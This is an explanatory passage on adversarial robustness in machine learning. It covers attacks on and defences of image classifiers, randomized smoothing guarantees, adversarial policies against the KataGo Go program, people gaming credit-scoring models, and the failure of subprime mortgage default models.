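An attack suited to the added operation lowers MeanSparse's score to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the network it was built on. The operation therefore seems to have made the network harder for AutoAttack to fool without making it more robust. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%.

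Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. This raised robust accuracy to 76.4%, with an ordinary accuracy of 91.9%. But Wang used a different set of attacks, on a quarter of the test images, and the original network scored 74.1% under the same conditions. On the standard test, the record is still about 74%, so an attacker can make the best model wrong about roughly one image in four.

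### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A loss of 5.9 points sounds small, but it means that the model gets 6.4% of ordinary images wrong instead of 0.5%, about thirteen times as many. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that attackers alter a share q of the images, and that the undefended model gets all of those wrong. Using Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the two models are equally accurate when:

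99.5(1 − q) = 93.7(1 − q) + 73.7q

This gives q ≈ 7%. If attacks are rarer than that, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall. A developer might still prefer the robust model, because attackers choose the cases where a mistake benefits them most.

Bunzel compared all 186 defended models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The gaps below are average losses of ordinary accuracy, in percentage points.

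| Test | Defended models | Average ordinary accuracy | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to an undefended model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the defence itself, since the best undefended models often have better designs. It's still approximate, because about half of the matches are to a related design instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Some defended models also had extra training data that their undefended counterparts lacked, which would make the loss look smaller than it is. Only two defended models beat their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

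Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must lower its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, which concluded that the loss is inherent, and a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues, which argued that a better definition of robustness could reconcile robustness with accuracy. A simple example shows how the loss could be unavoidable. Suppose a model can tell two kinds of object apart by shape, which is right 90% of the time, or by faint texture, which is right 99% of the time. An attacker can give an object the other kind's texture but can't change its shape. When the two cues disagree, the model has to follow one of them. Following the texture gives 99% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack, while following the shape gives 90% in both cases. No training method can produce a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary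 images and 90% accurate under attack.

The argument depends on the robust cue being worse. People recognise almost everything in ordinary photographs and are rarely fooled by changes this small, so photographs probably contain robust cues that are nearly perfect. If so, much of the lost accuracy comes from networks failing to learn those cues, and better training could reduce the loss. The trend is consistent with this. The average ordinary accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024, although it was higher in 2023, at 93.2%.

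Developers can also choose a different balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. A method called MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and RobustBench lists it with an ordinary accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Its ordinary accuracy is 1.5 points higher than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and its robust accuracy is 4 points lower. Researchers are still trying to improve both at once. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its training method with nine others from the previous five years that had the same aim.

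### A predicted ceiling near 90%

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it reads:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

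N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. The researchers calculated that the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their own record-setting network used just over 10²¹ operations.

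The formula was useful for planning. It suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data, and a network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder scored one point higher with the same amount of computation. The 90% ceiling is much less certain, because it comes from extending the trend to about a billion times as much computation.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They labelled about 64% correctly. If they had labelled all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on the same images before the attack, so the low resolution of CIFAR-10 images explains only part of their errors.

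Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and OpenAI's GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example when an altered horse looked like another animal. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

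This suggests that the standard test makes robust networks look somewhat worse than they are, but even allowing for that, they trail people by 17 points. The two figures near 90% may also match partly by coincidence, because one is a forecast for networks that don't exist and the other depends on images designed to fool one particular network. Attacking a more robust network would produce different images, which might mislead people more often.

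### Defences that looked strong

MeanSparse lost only about two points of accuracy under attack when researchers designed an attack for it, but other defences have lost nearly all of theirs. RobustBench lists four, published in 2019 and 2020, with robust accuracy between zero and 1.4%, although their ordinary accuracy is 89% or more. A fifth, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% when researchers repeated the attacks from more starting points. An attack designed for the method reduced a related model's accuracy to 0.16%.

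Defences like these often only hide the gradient from the attack. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient. Because the rounded image is close to the original, this gradient points in nearly the right direction. The attacker can then test each altered image on the complete model. Researchers used a more general version of this method against MeanSparse.

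Another approach is to make images that fool a simpler model and use them to attack the defended one. One defence on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.20% once researchers added images designed to fool the network it was built on. Wang found the same weakness in an early version of the distance-based method, which appeared to resist attacks only because the attacks couldn't follow its gradient. Images made to fool the network's original last layer also fooled the new one.

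A good test must therefore include attacks designed for the particular defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that also recommends using several different attacks and confirming that each has run long enough to stop improving. AutoAttack automates both of these steps but can't adapt to a new defence. Designing attacks for a new defence is usually left to the defence's own designers, who have little reason to improve an attack after it fails.

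### Guarantees from random noise

Some methods provide a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to get such a proof using any classifier f that works well on noisy images. *Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them with f, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

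Suppose that f labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability at least p₁, and gives any other label with probability at most p₂. The smoothed classifier then answers "cat" for every image within this ℓ2 distance:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01:

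R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that f's outputs on them can't differ much overall. Measured in standard deviations of a normal distribution, the probability of "cat" falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ. A change of length 0.5 lowers it from 2.33 to 1.33 at worst, which is still a probability of about 91%. The probability can't fall to 50%, where another label could be equally likely, unless the change has a length of at least 1.16. This bound holds however irregular f is and whatever method the attacker uses.

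The guarantee is narrow. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, would move each number by less than one step out of 255. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes up to about five times as long. The guarantee also ensures only that the predicted label won't change, so it can hold for an image the classifier gets wrong. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported that 49% of images were both correctly labelled and protected against any change shorter than 0.5.

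Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly, so developers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. To be 99.9% sure that p₁ is at least 0.99, a developer needs 688 copies that all get the same label, and more if any get a different one. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual number at thousands to tens of thousands per image, and argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee is too high for critical security uses. Its networks instead have a fixed limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

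Researchers have extended smoothing to some other kinds of change, such as geometric changes, but each proof covers only the kinds it was written for. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that take both images and text, but its guarantees cover only the image.

A proof gives a lower limit on a model's robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit, so together they can determine it almost exactly. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the limits are 32.24% and 32.64%. But that network's accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%, less than half that of the best undefended model.

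### Other kinds of change

Adversarial training may not help against changes it didn't include. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by training three copies of a network on ImageNet photographs, half of which had partly transparent geometric patterns laid over them. The copies became more resistant to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people identified more than 93% of photographs correctly under one of the patterns, even at its most opaque.

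The researchers also compared 36 models on six groups of changes, including these patterns, blur and noise, and artistic versions of objects. None of the changes used the models' gradients, so the test was closer to unfamiliar conditions than to a determined attack. Failure rates were about 13 points lower on average for models with ten times as many parameters, and about 3 points lower for models with ten times as much training data. Larger models also tended to have more data, so these figures partly measure the same thing. The model with the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, was trained on a carefully selected dataset. Some models trained on about 155 times as much data did nearly as well.

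Resistance to attack can make a model worse in unfamiliar conditions. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found that, among models of the same design, those more resistant to attack tended to do worse on natural changes. The earlier results on video frames suggest the same tradeoff. A developer who expects a camera to encounter fog more often than attacks may therefore be better off without adversarial training.

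### Go programs

Image classifiers might be a special case, since they still make ordinary mistakes and the limits on what an attacker may change are somewhat arbitrary. The board game Go avoids both problems. Its best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the final score shows who won. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo had surpassed an earlier program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

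The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, that adversary lost all 1,000 games.

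They then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, which found a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it, but it won 97% of games against KataGo playing at a strength well above that of the best humans. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

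Searching through more possible continuations before each move helped the Go program KataGo only a little. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was a form of adversarial training that KataGo's developers had already begun, in which a small share of its practice games started from ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's convolutional design had caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against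 each program.

| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before these defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, first adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, second adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

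The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defended program used 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat, so an attacker could feasibly try again.

Nearly all the successful adversaries still used rings, varying only slightly in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle once they know the trick. The programs learned to defend against the versions they had seen, much as the image networks learned to ignore patterns only in familiar colours. One adversary also found an unrelated way to make the December 2023 program give away two stones for no benefit. This adversary won 91% of games when the program used 512 visits, but did less well when the program searched further.

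In Go, Tseng and colleagues note, playing well on average does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attack, since perfect play would do both. Even so, the programs were not robust. Defending against any one known adversary took little computation, but in the nine-round experiment the search for new adversaries used 18 times as much as the defence did. Faster ways to find attacks could therefore help defenders train a program against many more of them before releasing it. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating a program while it is in use, so that an attacker can't keep practising against a fixed opponent.

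## Under what conditions can people game a model that scores them?

People who game a model, unlike those who attack one, only want it to decide in their favour. Lipton's example is the credit score, which should be higher for people who are more likely to repay. One input is how much a person owes compared with their credit limit. Someone who owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit is using 60% of it. If the bank raises the limit to $10,000, they are using 30%, and their score may go up even though they owe the same amount and have no more money to repay it. They can also try to raise their score by opening new accounts, because it counts accounts in good standing.

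Lipton adds that the credit companies FICO and Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings and suggest guides to improving them. This is weaker evidence of gaming than it sounds, because a guide might tell people to pay off debt, which makes them safer borrowers as well as raising their scores. Even a higher credit limit may give lenders some information, since a bank has some reason to check a customer's record before granting one. Lipton says only that gaming "may" invalidate the score's predictive power.

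An experiment on credit-builder loans, which customers take out mainly to build a record of regular payments, comes closer to a test. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022) randomly encouraged some members of a credit union to take one. The study included 1,531 members in St. Louis, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product and Credit Counseling*. On average, the loans had no effect on credit scores. Members without other loans did better, but those who already had other loans did worse because some fell behind on their existing payments.

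It is unclear whether the loans made the score less accurate. One version of Burke and colleagues' *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reports suggestive evidence that they weakened the score's power to predict default in some cases, while another says that its predictive power stayed intact. In the experiment, members who took the loan went on to improve their scores relative to those who didn't, even though the loan had no average effect on scores. Trying to raise a score can therefore be a sign of a good borrower.

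### A lender with one feature

How gaming affects a model's accuracy depends on who does it. For example, say a lender has 100 applicants: 50 good borrowers, who will repay, and 50 bad borrowers, who won't. The lender knows only whether each applicant's debt use (the share of their credit limit they are using) is low or high. Debt use is low for 80% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones. If the lender approves everyone with low debt use and rejects the rest, it correctly approves 40 good borrowers and rejects 40 bad ones, so it is 80% accurate.

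Applicants then find out about the rule, and some of those with high debt use get their limits raised so that it looks low.

| Who fakes low debt use | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved | Accuracy in use | Accuracy on the stored test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Half of those with high use | 45 | 30 | 65% | 80% |
| Everyone with high use | 50 | 50 | 50% | 80% |
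| Only good borrowers | 50 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Only bad borrowers | 40 | 50 | 40% | 80% |

The stored test set gives 80% every time, because its records date from before anyone had a reason to change them. If a share g of the good borrowers with high debt use fake it, and a share b of the bad ones, the true accuracy in percent is:

accuracy = 80 + 10g − 40b

Faking low debt use corrects one of the lender's mistakes if the borrower is good and causes a new one if the borrower is bad. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) makes the same point about classifiers in general: strategic behaviour does harm only when the person should have been rejected. Here, four times as many bad borrowers as good ones have high debt use, so accuracy falls unless good borrowers are at least four times as likely as bad ones to fake low use.

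### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this kind of problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Their example is a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is highly correlated with success at school, but parents who know that the school counts books can buy an attic full and never read them. The game has three steps:

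1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) any set of features.
2. Contestant, whose real features are x, may change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′).
3. Jury classifies x′, and is right if the decision matches the correct label for x.

Contestant chooses the x′ that gives the highest value of:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale. Someone whom Jury would already accept changes nothing, while someone it would reject makes the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, if that cost is below 2.

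Jury's accuracy is the share of people for whom f(x′) is the correct label. This is a case of performative prediction, since the classifier affects the population it will classify, but here Jury can work out people's response in advance from the costs. Hardt and colleagues call the highest accuracy any classifier can achieve in this game the *strategic maximum*. If every applicant in the lending example can show either level of debt use at almost no cost, the strategic maximum is 50%. Everyone will show whichever level the lender rewards, so the lender ends up approving all the applicants or none of them, and it needs another feature to do better.

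Finding the best rule can be hard when there are many features, even if Jury knows every cost. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally best rule is intractable, under a similar assumption. These are worst-case results, but a lender with one two-valued feature, for example, has only four rules to compare.

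A lender usually has less information than this. As Hutton and colleagues point out, it sees people's features only after they have changed them, so it can't always tell how the same people would have responded to a different rule.

### Gaming and improvement

The game assumes that changing a feature never changes the correct answer. But applicants can also lower their debt use by paying off debt, which may make them more likely to repay the loan. Suppose all 50 applicants with high debt use do this, and it turns the 40 bad borrowers among them into good ones. When the lender decides, it sees 100 applicants with low debt use, just as it would if those 50 had faked it. It approves them all either way, but 90 repay instead of 50.

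People can change what a model measures by changing the outcome itself, which is improvement, or without changing the outcome, which is gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) object that earlier work tended to treat all strategic effort as undesirable. They ask when an evaluator can choose a rule that makes people improve. Their main example is a student who divides a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework, while the teacher sees only the marks.

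Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test mark and 2 to the homework mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework mark alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade fastest. If the grade is the sum of both marks, studying adds 4 points an hour and cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies, even though studying raises each mark more slowly.

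It stops working if cheating is too easy. In general, the teacher can find weights that make the student spend all the time studying if, and only if:

(study's effect on test / cheating's effect) + (study's effect on homework / copying's effect) ≥ 1

With the numbers above, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, it would be 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8. The student could then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. No choice of weights would prevent this. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a more complicated grading scheme wouldn't help, because a weighted sum can produce any mix of effort that another scheme rewarding higher marks can. The proof assumes that the student responds perfectly and that the teacher knows how much each activity raises each mark.

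Repeated tests can also make improvement worthwhile, because people keep some of their real ability between tests but have to game each test anew. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, study people who face a series of increasingly difficult tests and lose some skill between them. In a simplified version, every test requires a score of 10, gaming costs $2 a point, improvement costs $3 a point, and a fifth of any real ability fades before the next test. Someone starting from zero would pay $20 to game one test and $30 to prepare for it honestly. For two tests, gaming costs $40 and honest preparation costs $36, because the person has to replace only 2 points before the second test. Huang and colleagues show that a suitable series of tests can make honesty the better strategy in the long run. If the series is badly chosen,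 gaming remains the better strategy, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

Some responses are hard to classify as either gaming or real improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, from working harder to cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three (working more effectively, teaching more and working harder), but others, such as coaching, are more debatable. People can also harm themselves in trying to get a better score. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument that parents might give up food stamps or public housing because a tool estimates risks to children partly from their families' use of public services, and the parents fear being rated as high risk.

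### When people will game a model

People have a reason to change a feature only if the benefit is greater than the cost. Suppose that a lender approves anyone using less than 30% of their credit limit. A loan is worth $200 to each applicant, and lowering that share by one percentage point costs $10 in time and fees. Applicants using between 30% and 50% will game the rule. Those below 30% don't need to, and those above 50% would have to spend more than the loan is worth. If the loan were worth $400, the range would extend to 70%. A model may therefore work well for small loans and then fail when lenders use it for larger ones, even if gaming is no easier.

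People also need some idea of what the model rewards. Keeping the rule secret makes gaming harder, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot about the rule from the model's decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy gives an advantage to people with inside knowledge. In the lending example, secrecy could also make the model less accurate. Bad borrowers are more likely to have high debt use, so they have more reason to look for the rule. If only they found it, accuracy would be 40%, compared with 50% if everyone knew it.

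Most people probably know only part of how a model scores them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that a model may be proprietary or too complex to understand, and that people may not know how changing one feature affects another. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) likewise treats people as acting on possibly inaccurate beliefs about a system. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a lender rewards having many accounts might open several and lower their chances of getting a loan.

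When people change a feature, whether accuracy falls depends partly on whether the change also affects the outcome. That depends on how they change it as well as on the feature itself. For example, people can lower their debt use by paying off debt, which makes them less likely to default, or by getting a higher credit limit, which may not. Most models include some features that people can change without affecting the outcome, because these features improve accuracy as long as nobody changes them, as they did in Nastl and Hardt's 16 prediction tasks.

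Accuracy also depends on who can easily game the model. In the lending example, accuracy falls to 50% if everyone can fake low debt use but rises to 90% if only good borrowers can. A feature is most at risk when bad borrowers can fake it about as easily as good borrowers, or more easily.

Researchers disagree about how often all these conditions hold. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game an algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even if its operator discloses a lot about it. They are responding to companies and officials who say that algorithms must stay secret to prevent gaming. One factor they consider is how closely the model's features are tied to what should ideally decide the outcome. Hardt and colleagues are more pessimistic and warn that public scrutiny could make a classifier useless. Each view may be right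 about different features. For example, someone can raise a credit limit with one request but cannot quickly build a ten-year record of paying on time.

### Why unequal gaming destroys information

If everyone games a score by the same amount, the score may lose no information. Suppose two borrowers would score 60 and 40 without gaming, and each adds 20 points by gaming. They now score 80 and 60, so a lender who knows about the 20 points can subtract them. If only the weaker borrower games, both score 60 and the lender can't tell them apart.

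In the lending example, by contrast, accuracy fell to 50% when everyone gamed because debt use had only two values. Borrowers who already had low debt use couldn't lower it further, so the others caught up with them. On a scale with enough room at the top, everyone can move up and stay in the same order.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe each person by two characteristics. The *natural action* is what the person would do if nobody were judging them, and *gaming ability* reflects how cheaply they can do more than that. An observer sees only the result, which mixes the two. A related paper by Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, uses a simple formula for what the observer sees:

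x = η + mβγ

Here η is the natural action and γ is gaming ability. The decision depends on x with strength β, and m measures how easy x is to manipulate. If γ is the same for everyone, x is η plus a constant. If γ varies, a high x could come from either a good borrower or a skilled gamer.

Suppose that η and γ vary equally and are unrelated, and that m = 1. The share of the variation in η that x explains is then:

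R² = 1 / (1 + β²)

| Strength of the decision's dependence on x (β) | Share of variation in natural actions explained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% |

When the lender ignores the feature, nobody games it, so it is perfectly informative about natural actions. As the lender gives it more weight, it reveals less about natural actions and more about gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik prove that the same result holds under much more general conditions.

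They also find that a score can become less useful to one observer when another starts using it. If landlords start checking credit scores too, people have more reason to game them, and lenders may learn less from them. Most scores combine several features, and people may be good at gaming one but not another. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends the model to such scores.

The loss is smaller when gaming ability goes with quality. If η and γ have a correlation of ρ, and β = 1, the formula becomes:

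R² = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of 0.8 raises the share explained from 50% to 90%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 25%. The cause is the same as in the rows of the lending table where only good or only bad borrowers fake low debt use. Economists have long known about the favourable case. Frankel and Kartik explain that in Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, no information is lost if better people always find it easier to do more of what the observer rewards. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) gives a numerical example in which manipulation improves even a naive model's predictions, because people who find manipulation easier also tend to have higher outcomes.

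### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Discussions of gaming often cite Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version, as Frankel and Kartik quote it, a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" when people start using it to control something. The popular version leaves out "tend to", and it is wrong when only good borrowers can fake low debt use, because making debt use a target then makes it a better measure.

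Trying to raise a score can also damage what it measures. Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. A student who cheats makes test marks less informative and also loses time they could have spent learning. Some of the credit union members who took credit-builder loans fell behind on their other debts, so loans meant to improve their credit records made them worse borrowers.

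The Lucas critique, from a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas, is that a relation estimated under an old policy may not hold under a new one, because people's behaviour depends on the policies they face. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* applies this to lenders that assess borrowers by their use of apps and social media. Once such data affect lending, borrowers have a reason to behave differently online. Lucas's argument implies only that old data may not show how a measure will change, whether for better or worse. It therefore applies to every row of the lending table in which somebody responds to the rule, including the one where accuracy rises to 90%.

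### People who do not respond rationally

All these models assume that people weigh benefits and drawbacks correctly. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, citing recent evidence that people depart from it substantially. They consider three biases. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, and may react more strongly to a possible loss of $80 than to a possible gain of $100. People also judge results against a personal reference point, so someone just below a cut-off may make a small effort while someone far below it gives up. Finally, people exaggerate small probabilities, for example by having repeated tests for a disease that affects only 0.5% of the population.

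A lender that prepares for rational applicants can make two kinds of mistake. One is to reject borrowers it wants to approve, which Lv and colleagues call *over-defence*. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants with debt use below 30%, and applicants will spend up to $200 to lower theirs, at $10 a point. The lender expects them to lower it by up to 20 points, so it moves the cut-off to 10%. An applicant at 25% now has to spend $150 to get the loan. A rational applicant would pay. Someone who gives costs twice the weight of gains would feel the $150 as $300, which is more than the $200 limit, so they wouldn't pay and the lender would reject them.

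In *under-defence*, people game more than the lender expects. An applicant at 35% would have to spend $250 to get approved, which is more than the loan is worth, so the lender assumes they won't. If fear of rejection makes the loan feel worth $300, they will spend the money and get approved. Lv and colleagues prove that either mistake lowers accuracy if it affects enough people relative to the errors the model would make anyway.

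The same biases can protect a lender that has made no preparations. In the example with 100 applicants, suppose loss aversion stops three quarters of those with high debt use from faking low debt use, whether they are good or bad borrowers. Accuracy then falls from 80% to 72.5%, instead of to 50%. A lender that ignored debt use because it expected everyone to fake it would have no information left and would be right only half the time.

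## What has gaming done to predictions in practice?

In the lending examples, borrowers faked the feature that the lender measured. A scoring model can also lose accuracy when borrowers fake nothing, if lenders stop checking what the model leaves out. This seems to have happened with US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records.

Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) reports that lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Investors saw documented facts such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). A loan officer could also gather *soft information*, which an outsider can't verify, such as signs that an appraiser had overstated the home's value.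 University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and upcoming expenses as other examples. Because investors couldn't verify this information, they wouldn't pay more for a carefully checked loan, so a lender that planned to sell the loan had little reason to pay for the checks.

Suppose, for example, that 100 applicants have the same credit score, but 80 have a 5% chance of defaulting and 20 have a 40% chance. If a lender interviews them all and rejects the risky 20, its expected default rate is 5%. If it stops interviewing and lends to everyone, the rate rises to 12%, even though the applicants haven't changed. A default model trained on the earlier loans would still predict 5%.

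### The subprime default model

Rajan and colleagues used vendor data covering over 90% of securitised subprime loans. Their sample had about 2.9 million home-purchase loans made between 1997 and 2006. They first looked for signs that lenders were using less soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% by 2006. Borrowers with the same credit score also came to pay more similar rates, especially at low scores.

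The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans on average. The model predicted whether a borrower would default within two years, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They applied the model unchanged to later loans.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Underprediction (percentage points) |
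|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The predictions fell partly because borrowers looked safer by their credit scores, which rose from an average of 611 in 2001 to 636 in 2006. The gap for 2006 is probably an underestimate, because the data end in May 2008, when some of those loans were less than two years old.

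The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among loans from 2006, the underprediction was about 8 points smaller when the credit score was 70 points higher, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher. The underprediction was also larger for borrowers who had given little or no proof of their income and assets, which left more for a loan officer to find out. With separate models for borrowers with little and full documentation, each retrained every year on all earlier loans, the underprediction for 2006 was 20.1 points for the first group and 9.8 points for the second. In 2001 and 2002 there was no reliable difference between the groups.

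Retraining the main model on all earlier loans reduced its underprediction from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006, but the remaining errors were still large. The researchers also checked whether such models fail every year, regardless of how many loans lenders sell. For loans with little documentation from 1999 and 2000, models trained on the preceding years underpredicted defaults by less than one point, which could have been chance.

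### Other explanations for the mortgage errors

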